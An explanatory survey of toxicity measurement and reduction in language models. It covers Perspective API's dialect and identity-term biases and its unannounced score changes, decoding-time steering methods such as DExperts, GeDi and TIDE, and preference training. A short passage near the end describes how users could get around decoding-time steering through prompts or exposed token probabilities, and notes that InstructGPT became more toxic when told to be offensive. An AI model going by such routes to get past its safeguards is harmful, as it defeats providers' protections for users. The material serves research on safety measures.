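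Perspective was free and fast, and its developers published more documentation than most companies do. Once the main benchmarks included it, researchers also needed it to compare their results with other people's. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this convenience led people to use Perspective well beyond the purposes anyone had validated. They cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress that compared Perspective's classifications with human judgments of political incivility. The best threshold gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.33 out of 1. This poor result is partly due to the choice of tool, because a politician can be uncivil without being toxic in Perspective's sense.

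### Dialect and identity terms

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports Perspective's scores for pairs of phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English would understand as equally harmless, scored 95%. A few examples can't show how often this happens, so most of the study examines larger collections of tweets.

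Sap and colleagues used two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdsourced annotators had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using the same program that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. Annotators were more likely to label a tweet offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the second (0.35) the more its vocabulary resembled African American English.

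They then trained a classifier on each collection and checked its mistakes on tweets outside its training data. Each percentage below is a share of the tweets that the annotators did *not* give the label in question.

| Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier wrongly chose "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First classifier wrongly chose "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
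| Second classifier wrongly chose "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second classifier wrongly chose "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too harsh on African American English and too lenient on White-aligned English. This was not visible in the first classifier's overall accuracy, which was 94.3% for tweets in African American English and only 87.5% for those in White-aligned English. That is probably because annotators had called so many of the African American English tweets offensive that a classifier could do well by labeling nearly all of them offensive. The false-positive rates may also be too low, because if an annotator and the classifier both wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive, the classifier was counted as correct.

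On another 56 million tweets, both classifiers were more than twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive or abusive. To avoid relying on estimated dialect, Sap and colleagues also used tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons assume tweets are equally toxic, on average, across dialects.

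One experiment tested whether raters could do better by having different groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets, some after instructions to consider the dialect or the author's probable race. Without such instructions, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they were told to think about race. The drop suggests that some of the bias comes from raters who don't know how a phrase is normally used. But 75% of the workers were White, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily right.

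The finding that African American English is twice as likely to be flagged comes from two classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained themselves, though people often cite it as a finding about Perspective. Sap and colleagues also reported similar biases in Perspective. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data. The bias is clearly not limited to Perspective, but its size will vary with the classifier, the threshold and the text.

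Identity terms cause a related problem. In an early test by Jigsaw, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the raters had labeled the training comments correctly, but most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were abusive, so the model learned to treat identity terms as evidence of toxicity.

Perspective also misses abuse, especially outside English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In another study, German text received higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages. A platform that used one threshold for all languages would therefore moderate German text too strictly and let some Hindi abuse through.

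### The developers' replies

Jigsaw published its own findings on bias and held a public competition to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues say is rare for a commercial provider. Its main remedy was to add harmless sentences containing identity terms to the training data. Vasserman told Tech Brew that this teaches the model to distinguish an identity term from an attack. Jigsaw then tests the model on sentences that are identical except for the identity term.

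*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports the developers' figures as an AUC between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term in English, and concludes that Perspective is unbiased across these groups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It measures whether the scores are in the right order, not whether they fall on the right side of a threshold. If every harmless sentence about gay people scored 0.75 and every toxic one scored 0.95, the AUC would be 1.0, but a site with a threshold of 0.7 would still flag every harmless sentence.

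*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), a paper on an updated model, adds a stricter comparison, which checks whether harmless sentences with an identity term score lower than toxic sentences without one. This would expose a model that greatly raises the score of every sentence containing the term, but it still doesn't test a particular threshold. The test sentences also come from templates, so they are much more regular than what people write online. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023), an outside evaluation, tested Perspective after that update on deliberately difficult examples and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxicity. Such examples can show that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. Google's documentation still lists higher scores for words such as "Muslim", "woman" and "gay" as a limitation.

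Dialect bias is harder to fix by adding sentences, because it involves many ordinary expressions, some of which are insulting when another speaker uses them. Changing the raters might help more. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (2022), by Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues including Vasserman, recommends using raters who identify with the group a comment is about, and reports that they give more nuanced judgments. Outsiders can't tell how far Jigsaw followed this advice, because it didn't document who its raters were. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers can measure Perspective's biases but can't trace them to the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

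### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, as language changed and errors were found. But it didn't let users choose a version, and it warned that it couldn't announce every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences by rescoring old text.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. In the scores published in 2020, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic. By February 2023 only 11,676 did, although the text had not changed. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a fall of 49%, but their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts became non-toxic, while 232 became toxic. The number of complete passages scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

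The new scores may well be better, but comparing scores from different years can mislead researchers. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months after publication, they got 23.6%. Someone who compared a new method's fresh score with UDDIA's published one could therefore have claimed a 29% improvement even if both methods had produced the same text.

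Rescoring lowers some results more than others, which can change how models and methods rank. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to rival methods, and another method, DAPT, looked better. Rankings also shifted in HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models. Its maintainers had scored different models at different times and kept the older results. When the models were rescored, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of its output that counted as toxic. Because many models had similar shares, a drop from 10.7% to 9.0% was enough to move it that far. Only 13 models' values changed, but 24 models changed rank because those that moved displaced others. The least toxic models stayed near the top.

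Scoring the continuations with the new version of Perspective but keeping the old labels for the prompts creates another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and under the old labels the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the new version scores as mild. Milder prompts tend to lead to milder continuations, so the model looks less toxic than it would if the researchers had rescored both.

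Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the text their models generated, date every score and rescore old text before comparing results. For benchmarks such as HELM, they suggest scoring a fixed set of passages whenever someone adds a model. If those scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore all the models. These precautions would have worked well while the service was running, but they all depend on sending it more text.

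### One tool as filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's errors did more damage because people used it at several stages, to filter the text that models learned from, label training data for other classifiers, and score the results. They say this rewarded its errors instead of catching them.

A small invented corpus shows how that could happen. Suppose it has 1,000 passages, and a developer removes everything the tool calls toxic.

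| Kind of passage | The tool's verdict | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | Toxic | 100 | 0 |
| Polite insults | Harmless | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless text in a dialect that the tool misjudges | Toxic | 50 | 0 |
| Other harmless text | Harmless | 810 | 810 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 850 |

If a model writes each kind of text as often as that kind appeared in its training data, the toxicity of its output, as measured by the tool, falls from 15% to zero. The true figure falls from 14% to 4.7%, because the polite insults remain. The developer has made a real improvement but thinks the problem is solved. A third of the improvement the tool reports comes from the model no longer writing in the dialect.

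*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of text from models before and after attempts to make them less toxic. For text that Perspective scored above 0.75, the correlation between the scores and the human ratings dropped significantly after these attempts. One explanation is that the methods had removed most of the open abuse, so more of the text that still scored high was harmless. In that case, Perspective would make the treated models look more toxic than they were. Across all the text, correlations tended to be lower after filtering the training data or the output, but higher with PPLM, a technique that steers the model as it writes.

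The claim is therefore convincing for abuse that Perspective misses, because that abuse passes both the filter and the test. It is also plausible for harmless dialect that the filter removes. It doesn't hold for every error, and nobody has measured the overall effect. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of the literature. The loop also doesn't fully explain the improvements in Perspective scores. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained also got lower scores after filtering with C4's word list, which was made without Perspective. A proper test would have people who know the relevant dialects rate the output of filtered and unfiltered models, including the polite insults.

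Switching to another classifier doesn't necessarily remove the circularity. Detoxify, the open program that Shao and colleagues used to grade their experiments, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### What replaces Perspective

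Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective API's last day. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking access requests in February and won't help users move to another service. Some websites are replacing Perspective with general language models. In a support discussion at Discourse, which makes forum software, a user who asked whether to do this was told to use Discourse's AI automation feature.

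Researchers need a more stable tool than websites do because they compare results over years. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* recommends human labels where possible, or classifiers with public files and fixed versions. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should publish its settings and system prompt. The paper finds none of the existing tools adequate. For example, OpenAI's free moderation service runs under a name that always points to the latest model, so it could change as Perspective did. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers define toxicity in a written policy, but teams with different policies measure different things.

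For the longer term, Hartmann and colleagues want an independent body, funded by more than one source, to maintain several specialised classifiers. They point to Dynabench, an evaluation platform that Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. They say the same tool should not both label training data and grade the models built from it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and its instructions for raters. They haven't estimated what a replacement would cost.

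The same researchers ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and published an archive of the scores. It covers about 5.9 million texts, including RealToxicityPrompts and almost 2 million news-site comments. After Perspective closes, researchers can still compare new classifiers with it on these texts. To respect the original licences, the archive contains only identifiers and scores, so researchers must get each text from its source, and some posts may have disappeared by then.

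The archive doesn't restore earlier versions of Perspective. A 2021 paper may have used a version that scored the same sentence quite differently, and nobody outside Jigsaw can run that version now. If the models' outputs weren't published, other researchers can't check the paper's result even against the 2026 scores.

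## Steering word choice during generation in GPT-2

A developer can also make a model's output more polite during generation by changing the scores of candidate tokens before the program samples one. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2019 and 2021, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-2, which had no politeness training that might mask a method's effect. To compare the methods, they needed a standard way to prompt the model to produce toxic text.

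### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) published about 100,000 unfinished sentences for a model to continue. They took the sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Each model continued it for up to 20 tokens.

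Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and reported two measures that later studies adopted. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest Perspective score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If there were only two prompts, and their highest scores were 0.9 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and toxicity probability would be 50%.

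GPT-2's toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, was 88% for toxic prompts and 48% for harmless ones. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity in each continuation would be enough to produce the 48% figure, because 1 − 0.974^25 is about 0.48. Even a chance that small matters in an autocomplete feature, which produces a great many continuations.

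The harmless prompts are also more provocative than ordinary text. Half of the original sentences scored as toxic, but only 22% of the prompts did, so more than a third of the harmless prompts must begin sentences that scored as toxic. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested without steering wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others merely contained an opening quotation mark or broke off after a phrase such as "full of".

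Larger models did no better. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had a toxicity probability of 50% for harmless prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on another large model, reports that even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to produce at least one continuation that, according to Perspective, most people would call toxic. It adds that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for a product.

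### Banning words and shifting the vocabulary

Gehman and colleagues first tried a word list, the same one Google had used to clean C4. They set the probability of every word on it to zero, so GPT-2 could never write any of them. Toxicity probability for harmless prompts fell only from 48% to 43%. A model in the middle of a hostile sentence can continue with a hostile word that isn't on the list.

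They also gave each token a fixed toxicity value, learned from labelled text, and raised the scores of the less toxic tokens. This reduced toxicity probability to 39%. The adjustment ignores the rest of the sentence, so it would treat "dirty" the same way in a remark about laundry as in an insult.

### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, made the adjustment depend on the sentence. They ran two helper models alongside GPT-2. One, the expert, had further training on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. The other, the anti-expert, had further training on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. At each step, all three models read the text so far and score every token, and the program combines the scores:

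p = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ is the expert's, z⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the text so far is "I hate this", only three tokens can come next, and α is 2, the value Liu and colleagues used.

| Token | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idea" | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 42.2% | 87.9% |
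| "damn" | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | −3 | 42.2% | 0.2% |
| "thing" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.5% | 11.9% |

The anti-expert scores "damn" 2.5 points higher than the expert does, so with α = 2 the combined score for "damn" is 2 − 2 × 2.5 = −3. The expert and anti-expert give "thing" the same score, so its combined score doesn't change, and its probability falls slightly only because "idea" has gained so much. If α were 1, "damn" would still have a probability of 3.9%.

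Equivalently, the formula multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the token's probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For "damn", P⁺ is about 12% and P⁻ is about 69%.

Because the helper models score each next word using the whole sentence so far, they can also steer the choice between ordinary words that wouldn't be on a banned list. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, so the method makes "her" less likely.

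To keep the text sensible, the program first discards all but GPT-2's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability. The helpers then adjust the scores of the tokens that remain. They therefore can't introduce a bizarre word, but they also can't prevent an offensive one if all the remaining tokens are offensive.

### Results against PPLM and GeDi

Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with two earlier methods. PPLM (plug-and-play language models) applies a toxicity classifier to GPT-2's internal numbers. Before each token, it calculates which small changes to those numbers would lower the toxicity score, makes them, and repeats the process several times. GeDi (generative discriminator) uses one small helper model that can write in a toxic or a non-toxic mode. For each candidate token, it uses the probabilities in the two modes to calculate how likely the text is to be non-toxic.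 If "damn" had a probability of 12% in the non-toxic mode and 69% in the toxic mode, this would be 12 / (12 + 69), or about 15%, ignoring the earlier text. GeDi raises that number to a power ω and multiplies the token's original probability by the result.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, a version with 774 million parameters, on harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Seconds per continuation |
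|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Perplexity measures fluency here. A perplexity of 25 means that a larger GPT-2 model was on average as uncertain about each token in the continuations as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. The number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text measures diversity.

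DExperts with large helpers cut toxicity probability by three quarters and hardly changed diversity, but it raised perplexity by 27%. Most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the helpers. When Liu and colleagues had the non-toxic expert generate text alone, its toxicity probability was still 46.4%.

Using only the anti-expert works less well. In that version, GPT-2 takes the expert's place and the formula becomes softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻). In the example above, this would cut the probability of "thing" from 15.5% to 4.5%, although the anti-expert scores it no higher than "idea". Tripling GPT-2's scores widens the gaps between them, which may explain why the text became more repetitive, with the diversity of three-word sequences falling from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a weaker contrast between the models.

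Human raters saw a smaller improvement. They compared pairs of continuations and judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The automatic scores can show a larger improvement because the toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw randomly chosen ones, most of which would be harmless with either method. The raters found DExperts and unsteered GPT-2 equally fluent.

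DExperts also needs little training data. It reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi when its helper models were trained on a sample that included about 650 toxic comments. Training them took around three minutes on one graphics processor. A company could therefore train an anti-expert for the kind of language it wants to avoid.

PPLM's poor result is surprising, because Gehman and colleagues had reported a toxicity probability of only 17% for it. But PPLM was so slow that they generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, so it had fewer chances to produce something toxic. With 25, the same risk per continuation would give a figure between 17% and 37%, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across the prompts. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that PPLM reduced toxicity probability from 44% to 25% in a different model. PPLM probably works to some extent,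 but Liu and colleagues had to retrain its classifier for their larger version of GPT-2, and it may not have transferred well.

### Costs for dialect and fluency

A method can preserve fluency on average and still fail for some speakers. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this by measuring the steered model's perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity here reflects how well the model predicts what people write, not how natural its own writing is.

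Without steering, GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English that it had on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The ratio of 400 is an extreme case. GeDi's usual setting for ω is 30, which magnifies small differences. If one token has a 78% chance of being non-toxic and another has 68%, raising both numbers to the power of 30 favours the first by a factor of about 60. Perplexity was almost infinite at that setting, so Xu and colleagues used an ω of 0.3 for their main comparison. Some of the damage came from training the steering methods on comments and testing them on tweets, but this doesn't explain why minority speakers fared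 worse.

Crowdworkers compared continuations from steered models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. More than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. They preferred GeDi for relevance half as often when the prompt was in African American English as when it was in White-aligned English. All the steered models tended to change the subject after prompts in African American English. The sample is small, but the crowdworkers' judgments agree with the perplexity results.

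Xu and colleagues blame the annotator bias that Sap and colleagues found, because a helper trained on biased labels steers the model away from the dialect. DExperts learned from the same collection of comments, so it may well have the same problem, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it. They argue that such systems would force some people to switch to standard English to get a good answer. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

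*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared PPLM with a much simpler method, which generates up to four continuations and stops as soon as a classifier gives one a very low toxicity score. If none scores low enough, it returns the least toxic one. For harmless prompts, this reduced toxicity probability from 44% to 5%, compared with 25% for PPLM. Steering individual words therefore isn't necessarily the best use of extra computation. Combining the simpler method with strict filtering of the training data reduced the probability to 1%.

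Human raters agreed that the treated models were less toxic overall. But after the strongest treatments, they judged that most continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were harmless. In the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The same model shows why automatic comparisons between dialects need checking. When it continued tweets, its automatically scored toxicity probability was 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. But human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for White-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, especially African American English and text about minority groups. This is not evidence about steering, but Xu and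 colleagues found a similar pattern in steered models.

Perplexity can also hide bias. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves that if a filter picks from finished texts and accepts a text of *n* tokens with probability at least ε, that text's perplexity can rise by a factor of at most (1/ε)^(1/*n*). If a filter rejected 99% of all 100-token passages about women, the factor would be at most 100^(1/100), or about 1.047, so perplexity would rise by less than 5% even though the model had almost stopped writing about women.

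### Three methods from 2025 and 2026

DExperts needs two extra models, which someone has to train and run. Later researchers have tried to reduce that work.

**Self-constrained decoding.** Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use the model's own layers in place of separate helpers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read off a provisional prediction after each one. The method identifies three of them:

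- The toxic layer is where the model's internal numbers differ most between a safe answer and an unsafe one.
- The safety layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the toxic layer's.
- The "hallucination" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

For each token, the program calculates q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T from the token's probabilities in the hallucination (q_H), safety (q_S) and toxic (q_T) layers. The token's new score is log(q_E / q_B), where q_E is its probability in the final layer. Suppose two tokens both have a final-layer probability of 0.4, but q_B is 0.6 for the rude one and 0.1 for the polite one. The rude token's new probability is then 0.14 and the polite token's is 0.86. The score is undefined when q_B is zero or negative, which the formula allows. The method also excludes any token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of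 the top token's.

Dong and colleagues tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each on SafeEdit, a collection of hostile prompts meant to elicit many kinds of harmful answers, including insults. The new method raised the average share of answers that a classifier judged safe by 11.8 percentage points. For Llama2-7b-chat, the share rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, compared with 59.6% for SafeDecoding, another decoding method. DINM, which edits the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), reached 95.2% but damaged fluency more. Combining DINM with the new method raised the share to 98.8%.

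A faster version always uses the same toxic layer and improves safety by 9.3 points on average. Dong and colleagues say it takes only about 2.17% more time than the unmodified model, but their own timings range from 14% less to 16% more, perhaps partly because the answers differ in length.

*Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (Tian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains one small model on about 262,000 safety examples and uses it to guide several larger ones. Just before a larger model scores the tokens, the program replaces that model's internal numbers with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% the small model's. A further training step translates between the two models, which would otherwise represent the same word with different numbers.

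The results are weak. Tian and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the 1,199 most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, toxicity fell from 41.87 to 38.59 in a finance model, but only from 46.18 to 46.17 in a medical one. They argue that the text improved more than the scores suggest, and give two examples. In both, the steered model continues with "up the upcoming re-election", which makes little sense after the second prompt, an unfinished piece of dialogue containing an insult. These examples suggest that the method sometimes avoids an insult by producing text that doesn't follow from the prompt.

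**Test-time detoxification.** Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the decoding alone and change how the model receives the prompt. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, TIDE, makes small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each version, and checks which changes lower the toxicity score. It estimates the direction of change as

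g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

where X is the prompt's embeddings, Φ is the toxicity of the resulting continuation, each Uᵢ is a random change, μ is its size, and N is the number of changes tried. The program then moves X a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g. With a single number in place of X, suppose that increasing it by 0.1 lowers toxicity from 0.70 to 0.65. Then g is −0.5, so the program increases the number further. It stops when toxicity falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the nearest tokens are still those of the original prompt.

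Saglam and Kalogerias also retested older methods on GPT-2 Large, using the same 1,199 provocative prompts. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.1, so it almost always chose the most likely one. Without steering, 63.9% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation out of three, compared with 56.2% with DExperts, 25.0% with GeDi, and 0.3% with TIDE. Perplexity was 4.1 without steering, 4.2 with DExperts, 7.5 with GeDi, and 5.5 with TIDE. DExperts did far worse than in its original test, which used harmless prompts and more random sampling.

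The 0.3% overstates TIDE's success, because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the evaluation also uses Perspective. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this advantage and also scored the text with Detoxify, which isn't fully independent of Perspective. By that measure, average maximum toxicity on GPT-2 Large was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD, an older method that rates possible continuations with a small trained model. The gap was larger on Qwen3-4B, with 0.091 for TIDE and 0.237 for RAD.

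The stated reason for the threshold of 0.5 is that it agrees with human raters 88% of the time, but Gehman and colleagues measured that figure on web documents. On text written by GPT-2, agreement was 80%.

TIDE also generates many continuations. On GPT-2 Large, it tries eight changes plus the current version in each round and averages about 3.2 rounds, or roughly 29 attempts. Saglam and Kalogerias don't compare it with generating 29 ordinary continuations more randomly and keeping the least toxic. That would be a natural comparison, since four attempts worked well in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*.

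| Method | Models | Compared with | Result | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-constrained decoding (Dong and colleagues) | Four models of about 7 billion parameters | Two kinds of safety training, weight editing and SafeDecoding | Safe answers up by 11.8 points on average, or 9.3 in the faster version | From 14% less to 16% more time for the faster version |
| Output-layer fusion (Tian and colleagues) | Four versions of Llama 2 7B | The unsteered models, and fusion without the translation step | Toxicity down by 0.01 to 3.28 points out of 100 | A 3-layer model beside a 32-layer one; no timings |
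| TIDE (Saglam and Kalogerias) | GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B | Six methods on GPT-2, two on the others | Prompts with toxic continuations down from 63.9% to 0.3% on GPT-2 Large | 3 to 9 seconds per prompt, against about 1 for RAD |

These results can't show which method is best, because the tests used different prompts, models and measures. TIDE has the best results for reducing toxicity, but anyone who adopts it will need a different scorer once Perspective closes.

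### Who controls the decoder

All of these methods work while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged. GPT-2's files are public, so anyone can download them and run the model without the steering instead of having to break or trick it.

In a hosted service, the provider runs the decoder on its own computers, so the user can't turn off the steering by setting α to zero. The user has to get around it through the prompt instead. The weak result for DExperts on provocative prompts suggests that steering won't always prevent this.

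The provider loses some of this control if it shows customers the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada without having its files. OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they combined these with their helpers' scores and drew the tokens themselves. Toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The same access would let a customer choose tokens without any steering, or steer towards toxic text, a misuse that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A provider that relies on steering therefore has to apply it before returning any probabilities. A developer that publishes a model's files has no control over the decoder, so it has to build politeness into the weights, for example through preference training.

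## What preference training changes inside a model

Preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely, builds politeness into a model's weights. How easily someone can remove that politeness depends on what the training did to the parts of the model that produce insults.

### InstructGPT was polite when told to be

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The work had three stages:

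1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much the contractors would probably like it.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors.

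The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer one to the other. If an apology scores 1.5 and a rude retort scores −0.5, the difference is 2, and the probability that the contractor prefers the apology is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%. If contractors usually prefer apologies, the third stage makes apologies more likely, even for prompts whose answers nobody ranked, because the same weights produce every answer. The contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the model learned the average preferences of a small group.

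OpenAI tested the models on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without an instruction about tone. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores for the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | After imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

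Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When told to be respectful, its toxicity score was 16% lower, while GPT-3's hardly changed. When told to be offensive, it scored 40% higher than GPT-3. InstructGPT had mainly learned to follow instructions, including bad ones, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. This result is unsurprising, because OpenAI had asked the contractors who ranked answers for training to put helpfulness above harmlessness.

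Human raters also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when both models were told to be respectful. The test may understate how polite InstructGPT was to customers, because many of the prompts are hostile. On ordinary requests, contractors found its answers more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. Companies have since trained chatbots, often using written rules, to stay polite without being told to.

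### Direct preference optimisation

InstructGPT's training required a separate reward model and a complicated round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, minimises a number called the loss, which for one pair of answers is

L = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

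The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that people preferred, and y_l is the one they rejected.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training began.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference.
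- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the prompt is "The customer is", the preferred ending is "still waiting" and the rejected one is "an idiot". The numbers below are invented, β is 0.5, and the update is much larger than a real one.

| | "still waiting" | "an idiot" | σ(...) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
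| After the update | 15% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Before the update, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The program then calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts it slightly to favour the polite ending over the insult. Afterwards, the ratios are 15/10 and 5/20. The difference between their logarithms is 1.79. Multiplying this by β gives 0.90, and applying σ to the result gives 0.71.

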